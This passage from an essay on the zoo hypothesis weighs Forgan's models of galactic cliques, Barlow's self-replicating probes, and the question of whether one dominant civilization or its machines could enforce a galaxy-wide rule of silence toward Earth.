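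A chain is also a very strict test, because it considers only each civilization's immediate predecessor. A newcomer that this predecessor could not reach in time might still have received signals from an even older civilization as it developed. Forgan acknowledges that one long-lived early civilization could repair the chain wherever it broke. He considers this improbable, but that is a judgement, since he also says that nothing conclusive is known about how long civilizations last.

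### One club or several cliques

In his later paper, Forgan dropped the chain and counted groups instead. He scattered civilizations over a ring between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre and gave each one an emergence date and a lifetime. The earliest civilization becomes the "leader" of the first group. Another civilization joins that group if the leader's signals reach its home world before it emerges and the two can communicate before either dies out. The earliest civilization left over then leads a second group, and so on until every civilization belongs to a group. He ran each setting 30 times. A single group would be Bracewell's club, while several would be "galactic cliques", each with its own customs.

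Most settings produced cliques. Forgan first gave civilizations an average lifetime of 100,000 years. When their arrival times had a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilization formed its own group until the population passed 300. With a standard deviation of one million years, the number of groups levelled off at around three once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. A single group was within the statistical uncertainty but was not the typical outcome.

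Forgan found that civilizations are more likely to share a rule if they arise close together in time, whereas Hair favoured a wide gap. They disagree mostly because they assume different lifetimes. The gap has to be long enough for a signal to arrive but short enough that the sender still exists. Hair's first civilization survives its long lead, so a longer gap gives it more time to spread the norm. Forgan's civilizations last 100,000 years, so after a gap of even one million years, none would be left to pass the norm on. Forgan doubts that civilizations would naturally arise so close together, because something would have to synchronise evolution across the galaxy. Gamma-ray bursts are a proposed mechanism, but they can sterilise planets only within a few kiloparsecs.

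Forgan's count of cliques covers all of history, and in the widely spread case most of them never coexist, so they are not rivals. With 300 civilizations, lifetimes of 100,000 years and a standard deviation of 100 million years in arrival times, the galaxy would be empty almost nine-tenths of the time even during its busiest period. Such a galaxy has no shared rule, but it also rarely contains a civilization that could break one.

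Forgan gives three figures for how long civilizations must last for a single club to form: about 250,000 years in his discussion of lifetimes, one million in his conclusion and several million in his abstract. The figure in the abstract fits his stated method best. He used 500 civilizations for this test, and even with the narrowest spread, their arrivals stretch over about six million years. A leader who has to be alive to admit the last member must live about that long. By the same reasoning, his count of three groups seems too low for leaders who die after 100,000 years, so the trend in his results is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

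His method for forming groups is too strict because a civilization can join only through the leader, so if the leader has died, the surviving members cannot pass on its rule. The method is also too generous because it assumes that every civilization that hears from the leader in time automatically adopts its culture.

The zoo hypothesis would be much more plausible with several cliques than with many independent civilizations, provided that members kept to their clique's rule. If three cliques each had an independent 50 percent chance of choosing silence, all three would choose it one time in eight. With the same odds, a thousand independent civilizations would have no realistic chance of all choosing silence.

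### After the first signal arrives

Both of Forgan's models test whether a newcomer is in contact when it first becomes able to listen. Of the two civilizations born 20,000 years apart, the younger is on its own for 12,600 years before it hears from the older. No civilization in the galaxy has to wait much more than 100,000 years for a signal from an older one that keeps transmitting, because light crosses the disc in about that time. That is a small part of the life of a civilization that lasts millions of years. The models therefore show that civilizations may disagree at the start, but not that they will go on disagreeing.

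Outposts would shorten the wait. H uses the distance between home worlds, but a club with stations throughout the disc, like Schwartzman's, could contact a newcomer from nearby. Forgan thought spacecraft made hegemony even harder to establish, but his lower limit for their speed was humanity's record, which he put at about a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, ships could cross the galaxy in a million years, a small part of the lead Hair calculated. Hair and Hedman later built a spatial model of expansion. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) considers the two papers together and notes that such models give civilizations time to colonize the galaxy many times over before humans appeared.

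*Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations* (Lares, Funes and Gramajo, 2020) gives some support to the idea that new civilizations learn from older ones. It simulates civilizations that can send and receive signals up to a maximum distance, varying that distance, their average lifetime and the time between the appearance of new ones. Longer lifetimes raised the chance of contact more than larger numbers of civilizations did, and contact was most likely when a civilization first acquired the technology. A civilization that hears from others will therefore often do so as soon as it is able to, when it has few customs of its own about other species.

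Contact can also be one-sided. In their example, two civilizations are 100 light-years apart, appear 80 years apart and last 50 years each. The second hears the first for 30 years, although the first died out before the second appeared. A civilization could inherit a rule this way but could not negotiate one. Longer-lived civilizations could exchange messages, but at 32,600 light-years, a question and its answer would take 65,200 years.

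The idea that young species learn the rule from older civilizations' signals is also hard to reconcile with the zoo hypothesis, because we are a young species and have heard nothing. If the older civilizations treat every young species as they treat us, none of them learns the rule on becoming able to listen, and the older civilizations have to tell them later, when they admit them to the group. Until then, any of them could defect by broadcasting to the others. This matters little if Ball was right that hardly any civilizations are near our level, because there would seldom be another young species to hear from. In a very crowded galaxy, the older civilizations would have to shield young species from one another as well.

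Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes the science-fiction writer James Cambias on a related difficulty. A civilization that wants to exclude others from part of the galaxy has to let them know. Shooting at their ships is a poor way to do so and may start a war. The notice also has to be clear to every traveller but invisible to us. A tightly aimed beam or a message at the club's own stations might manage this, but having to announce a rule makes it harder to hide.

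Some recent authors have drawn more from Forgan's work than it can support. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) cites his 2016 paper in calling a single culture on a galactic scale "highly contrived", given the finite speed of signals. The speed of light does make such a culture slow to form and hard to maintain, but Forgan's model stops before his cliques begin to interact. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) raise Hart's objection again in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations…*. In a passage that Centauri Dreams reproduces, they quote Stapledon's remark that "different kinds of races were apt to have different policies for the galaxy". In his 2026 paper, Crawford still sees no reason to expect agreement. This fairly describes where civilizations would start, but a shared teacher would be a reason to expect them to agree later.

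Civilizations might also come to behave alike without any contact, in which case the speed of light would not matter. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes that old societies and super-AIs face similar pressures. As they grow wealthier, cooperation benefits them more and extra material resources benefit them less, so on the whole none has an incentive to colonize a galaxy. But the paper includes the silence in its evidence for this similarity, so the silence can't also serve as independent support. And a lack of interest in expansion would explain the absence of settlers but not the absence of a friendly message.

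A simulation in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) has a similar limitation. A dominant civilization left a small one alive because it had run out of colonization attempts or suitable planets nearby. The paper presents this as support for the zoo hypothesis, but the dominant civilization was not following a rule, and the outcome did not depend on it hiding.

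The remaining obstacle is political. Forgan accepts that cliques of civilizations could agree on a common rule once they were in contact, and that stellar motions would mix their territories, but he thinks they would probably meet with very different ideas about the rights of sentient beings. They might agree to disagree, or a clique that once took its treaty seriously might drop it as new members joined. Earth could lie in the territory of a conservative clique whose neighbours ignored its ban on contact. The zoo hypothesis requires one of the few outcomes in which everyone keeps quiet, and Forgan concludes that if such uniformity exists, somebody most likely imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of the rest.

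## Whether one dominant civilization, or its machines, could enforce the rule

If somebody imposed the rule on everyone else, how many civilizations wanted to break it would matter much less than how many could. Ball leaned toward this view in his original paper, since he expected the most advanced civilizations to control the rest, but he did not explain how.

### Where the idea of a galactic ruler comes from

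Bracewell, who gave the Galactic Club its name, also argued that the first civilization to travel would get everywhere before a second could evolve. His 1979 essay *Man's Role in the Galaxy* draws an analogy with human prehistory. An intelligent bear might eventually have evolved in North America, but people spreading out of Africa at a mile a year needed only about 10,000 years to get there, and their arrival prevented it. Migrants travelling at one percent of the speed of light would cover the 30,000 light-years to the galactic centre in three million years, whereas intelligence might take a billion years or more to evolve. *Preemption of the Galaxy by the first advanced civilization* (1982) makes the same comparison and suggests that the first civilization may be ours.

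Pre-emption of this kind rules out a zoo, because settlers who behaved like Bracewell's migrants would have taken Earth long ago. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch adapted the idea. Centauri Dreams reports that they considered a "pre-emptive civilization" that enforces rules on those that come later. It would need to reach as far as Bracewell's migrants without wanting to take land as they did.

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, suggested that a civilization millions of years ahead of us might impose "an absolutely stringent galactic hegemony". Its law, the "Codex Galactica", would forbid colonizing or contacting planets that already have inhabitants. They offered this as one of several possible social barriers to colonization and did not say how anyone would enforce it. Their main explanation for the silence was that settlers spread slowly. In their model with population growth,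 colonists from the nearest independent civilization could have reached Earth only if that civilization had lasted more than 30 million years. With zero population growth, the figure was 13 billion years. Slow settlement doesn't rule out fast enforcement, though, because a police force doesn't have to wait for a planet to fill up before moving on.

In *The Chief Entities* (1980), a revised version of an essay from the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good guessed that at least one advanced civilization in a hundred would avoid destroying itself or using up its planet. He thought the survivors would by now have settled their conflicts and formed a "United Worlds Organization", which would include police. He cited the fact that nobody has annihilated us as strong evidence for this, but an empty galaxy would explain that fact equally well.

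Good is known for the idea of an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outdoes any human at every intellectual task and can therefore design still better machines. He left open whether his rulers were machines of this kind, preferring "Chief Entities" to "Top Beings" because they "might be machines", or hybrids that he called biomachines. In his account, they keep quiet because intervening would bias their statistics and might undermine our motivation to work. Once we build an ultraintelligent machine, they will have to reveal themselves before we become "obstreperous". Good's version therefore has a deadline for contact, which most others lack. He expected the machine before the year 2000, but his version is consistent with a later date, though not with a long silence after the machine is built.

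### Wardens in every system

News of a breach would take 30,000 years to reach a capital 30,000 light-years away, and orders would take just as long to come back. Good therefore supposed that the galactic government was highly decentralized, with copies of a fixed constitution spread widely. A local warden with a copy could act within hours or days, and the speed of light would delay only changes to the constitution.

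Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, shows how such wardens might get into position, although he was proposing a way for humans to explore. Each self-replicating probe is really a collection of robots that mines a planetary system, builds a factory and sends copies to other stars. If a probe travels at speed v, covers a distance h in each hop and needs a time T_R to build its factory, the frontier advances at

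v_e = v / (1 + v T_R / h)

Barlow assumed that probes travel at one percent of the speed of light in hops of 100 light-years, with 1,000 years of building per hop. Each hop then takes 11,000 years, and the probes cross the galaxy in about 11 million years. A civilization that survives that long without meeting a rival attains what Barlow calls "galactic hegemony". It would know of every newcomer and could control what each one did.

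Hair's first civilization would have ample time to send its probes across the galaxy. But if 10,000 civilizations arose at an even rate instead of on his bell curve, they would be only a million years apart, and the probes would run into rivals. Making the probes ten times faster would not quite solve this, because building them would then take as long as travelling, and the crossing would still take two million years.

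Barlow expects rivals to fight, mingle or divide the galaxy into zones of control. He thinks we would see many probes if they mingled, and an all-out war would have consumed the solar system's smaller bodies and the gas clouds that still form stars. Zones are plausible because defenders have an advantage. An intruding probe has to brake from high speed, which takes a lot of energy over a long period and reveals its presence. It arrives short of fuel, and the machines already there can quarantine or disable it. Kipping recalls a more aggressive version from a 1983 paper by Sagan and Newman, in which some civilizations build machines that prey on other self-replicating probes.

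In Barlow's view, dividing the galaxy into zones weakens some objections to the zoo hypothesis, since Earth would lie within only one civilization's territory. This works much better for ships than for signals. A radio message arrives at the speed of light, so a warden near Earth would have no warning and would have to block it from every telescope we own. Stopping the transmitter would be far easier, but it may be in another civilization's zone. Silence therefore requires either one ruler for the whole galaxy or a treaty among the zones. A treaty would again require civilizations to agree, though far fewer of them.

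The wardens would not have to be perfect. Suppose there are 10,000 civilizations, and that each warden fails independently of the others.

| Civilizations that try to break the silence | Attempts that wardens miss | Probability of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | All (no wardens) | 0.000045 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.61 |

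The wardens can be fairly careless if few civilizations want to talk to us, but they have to be extremely reliable if half do. It is also doubtful that wardens built to one design would fail independently, because a trick that worked against one would work against the rest.

### Defectors inside the ruling civilization

If one civilization enforced the rule, many independent civilizations would no longer have to agree to it, but the enforcer's own colonies, factions and probes could still defect. Barlow's scheme involves about 400 billion factories, roughly one per star, built over some 1,000 generations. If each copy had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the rule, about 400 factories would lose it and pass the fault on to their descendants.

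Error correction could protect a probe's instructions from corruption. Suppose a probe holds five copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, and restores them by majority vote. The majority would be corrupt only about once in 10¹⁷ checks. Barlow instead repeats Keith Wiley's point that a human body goes through around 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, far more than the probes would need. That comparison is less reassuring, because many people get cancer.

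Error correction protects against accidental changes, but every copy would still preserve a flaw in the original instructions. It also doesn't stop a capable mind from reinterpreting its orders. Barlow suggests limiting the probes' intelligence, since surveying asteroids doesn't require human judgement. But policing other species is more demanding. They might outwit a simple probe, while a probe clever enough to outthink every newcomer might also find reasons to disobey.

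Under another of Barlow's safeguards, probes regularly ask Earth whether to continue, and they stop building more probes if 1,000 years pass without a positive answer. Enforcement machines with a similar rule would not long outlast the civilization that built them. Autonomous machines could replace the very long-lived early civilization that Forgan thought hegemony would need, but only if they operated without the supervision that was supposed to keep them under control.

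In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy, including internal ones, and control the major features of its domain. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging.

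A singleton would have no internal defectors, but only because the definition excludes them. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. An old civilization whose colonies can ignore it wouldn't count either. It's also unclear what a single decision-maker would amount to across 100,000 light-years. In practice it would be a shared policy that each warden applies by itself.

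Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep such a policy stable. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals, protect the record with error correction, and have AI systems with those goals check one another for drift. They concluded that the institution might pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They were writing about Earth's future, and their argument depends on building AI that reliably adopts the intended goals.

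Bostrom describes a possible kind of government, and Finnveden and his co-authors describe how one might last. Neither work is evidence that a galactic ruler exists, but they weaken Hart's argument that a culture's policy is bound to change over thousands of years. The harder problem for a galactic ruler is disagreement over new cases. Two wardens with identical goals might judge an unfamiliar species differently, and they could wait thousands of years to receive each other's reasoning.

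### Why would such a ruler leave Earth alone?

A civilization with machines around every star could have taken Earth at any time in the past few billion years. Even if it only wanted to study Earth, it would have had no reason to hide for nearly all of that time. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) argues that because Earth's life was visible from afar all along, the devices of any nearby civilization would have been "sprawling about" in plain sight by the time we appeared. Machines enforcing the rule must therefore have hidden from the start, in anticipation of us, or cleaned up later. Neither is impossible, but both require a plan to hide that was made before there was anyone to hide from.

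The economist Robin Hanson's "grabby" aliens are civilizations that expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy. Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare*, call them "loud" and estimate that they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Earth is clearly not in one of those regions, so if a civilization rules our galaxy, it is not grabby.

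If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, the same model implies that we should expect our galaxy to have ever had even one other active quiet civilization only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations turns loud. These estimates rely on the disputed idea that humanity's early appearance in cosmic history needs a special explanation. If they are roughly right, voluntary restraint would have to be extremely common, though an enforced ban on expansion could also keep the rate that low.

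On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson reasoned that if aliens are advanced but have not colonized, either no part of their civilization wants to or they have coordinated around an "anti-colonization 'rule'". In another post, about what UFOs would imply if they were alien craft, he argued that a world government reduces innovation but makes a civilization's largest structures more stable, perhaps for many millions of years.

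A dominant civilization would have a good reason to forbid settlement, because colonists light-years away could stop obeying it. A ban that applied everywhere would explain our empty neighbourhood better than a special fondness for Earth does. The civilization would also have a reason to watch us, because a young species that began to expand could undo the arrangement.

But a government that feared its own colonists would have to trust self-replicating machines instead. It might reduce the risk by using fewer of them. In a variant of Barlow's scheme, most stars receive only survey probes that cannot reproduce, which cuts the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000, to roughly 400 million.

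The ban on expansion also doesn't explain the secrecy. It would presumably work better if we knew about it, and an enforcer strong enough to impose it would have little to fear from telling us. The secrecy still depends on the motives Ball discussed, such as letting a young culture develop by itself. The zoo hypothesis therefore requires an enforcer with at least two policies, one against taking planets and one against being seen.

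### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch concluded that only two explanations of the silence remain: either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us. They reached the zoo hypothesis by ruling out its rivals, as Centauri Dreams describes. Interstellar travel looks feasible, since known physics would let us send a payload to another star this century. Even probes as slow as Voyager could explore the galaxy in a fraction of its age. (At Voyager 1's 17 kilometres per second, travelling 100,000 light-years takes about 1.8 billion years.) Short lifespans would explain the silence only if they affected every civilization. Models in which expansion leaves some regions unvisited are mathematically valid, but Crawford and Schulze-Makuch found it implausible that our region had stayed unvisited for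 four billion years.

They also put Hart's objection in statistical terms. If civilizations vary in how expansionist they are, then the more of them there have been, the more should be strongly expansionist, yet we see none of these. If there have only been a few civilizations, there may have been no strongly expansionist ones.

This argument counts just as much against a voluntary zoo, because a large population should also include some civilizations that are unusually keen to talk. A ruler could stop them by force, so the enforced version of the zoo hypothesis best survives the reasoning that led Crawford and Schulze-Makuch to it. In his 2026 paper, Crawford treats the lack of any reason for civilizations to share rules as a sign that they are rare, probably because one or more of the biological steps towards technology is very unlikely.

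But the argument by elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete. Ball's fifth answer, that others know of us and do not care, is neither a zoo nor an empty galaxy. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch would reply, fairly, that indifference has to be universal too. But if a ban on expansion were enforced and no one cared about being seen, that would also fit neither of their two options. We might then have missed the others only because they are few and far away.

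### What the keepers would have to hide

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch thought a zoo's waste heat, inhabited planets and debris would be hard to hide. Any civilization that uses energy must eventually release it as heat, and one that captured most of a star's light would glow in the infrared. Wright and colleagues argued in 2014 for searching for civilizations with such large energy supplies, and Suazo and colleagues set upper limits in 2022 on partial Dyson spheres (structures that collect part of a star's output) in the Milky Way.

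The science-fiction writer Cambias considers the hypothesis fatally flawed because the zoo's inhabitants would detect its keepers. "You can't have a Zoo without Zookeepers," he wrote. Keepers capable of large-scale interstellar operations would give off heat, radio waves and laser light, and they would need more energy the farther away they lived.

That objection is strong against an empire of energy-hungry worlds but weaker against machines that are already in place. One of Barlow's probes, at 10¹⁰ kilograms with fuel, carries about 4.5 × 10²² joules of kinetic energy at one percent of the speed of light, or some 70 years of humanity's present energy use. Its arrival would be hard to miss, but it could have arrived millions of years before anyone was looking. After that, a station using a gigawatt at Pluto's distance would release only as much heat as a dark body 40 kilometres wide absorbs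 from the Sun there. Astronomers have found only a small fraction of the bodies of that size beyond Neptune. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly proposes that civilizations whose AI runs their industry in space may expand in ways that are hard to observe.

The absence of infrared glow is also weak evidence about the distant past. Crawford cites 2025 work by Brian Lacki on what happens to a huge swarm of structures around a star when nobody maintains it. Collisions grind the swarm down, so it may not stay visible for long. The fragments add to the drifting debris that Crawford hopes to find in lunar soil.

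Inhabited planets are harder to hide than machines, but finding them would not show that anyone is running a zoo. Crawford notes that one Earth-like planet might give rise to technological species dozens of times over a billion years. If rich biospheres were common but we saw no technology, we might suspect that somebody was hiding it. The same observation would also fit a "great filter", a step between complex life and technology that almost no species gets past. Crawford thinks we may eventually have to send probes to other stars to tell these explanations apart. His and Schulze-Makuch's hope of deciding between a zoo and an empty galaxy within half a century therefore looks optimistic, unless we find evidence in the lunar soil.

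### Addressing the watchers

*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) separates a testable zoo hypothesis, in which probes may be exploring the solar system without trying to hide, from an untestable one, in which a civilization deliberately hides. Only the second fits Ball's idea of keepers who do not want us to find them, and if they hide well enough, even a more thorough search will not detect them.

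de Magalhães (2015), in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, suggested talking to them instead. Anyone studying us is presumably monitoring our broadcasts, so he proposed an invitation on ordinary radio and television, repeated by many stations and in several languages. It would acknowledge the zoo hypothesis, say that we want contact and may need help to survive, and ask for a reply on the same frequencies. An earlier invitation, on a website led by Allen Tough, assumed that the watchers could use the internet. Broadcasts already leak into space, and estimates of how far away others could detect them run from about 25 to 100 light-years. The plan would therefore add little to whatever danger we are already in.

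De Magalhães accepted that a reply was unlikely. A clear reply would confirm that the watchers exist, but silence would be very weak evidence against them. If one zoo in a hundred would answer such an invitation, silence should lower our odds of being in a zoo by only one percent. A ruler that has kept its wardens silent for millions of years has probably anticipated such an invitation, so the test is most likely to work if the rule allows an answer or if a warden is willing to break it.
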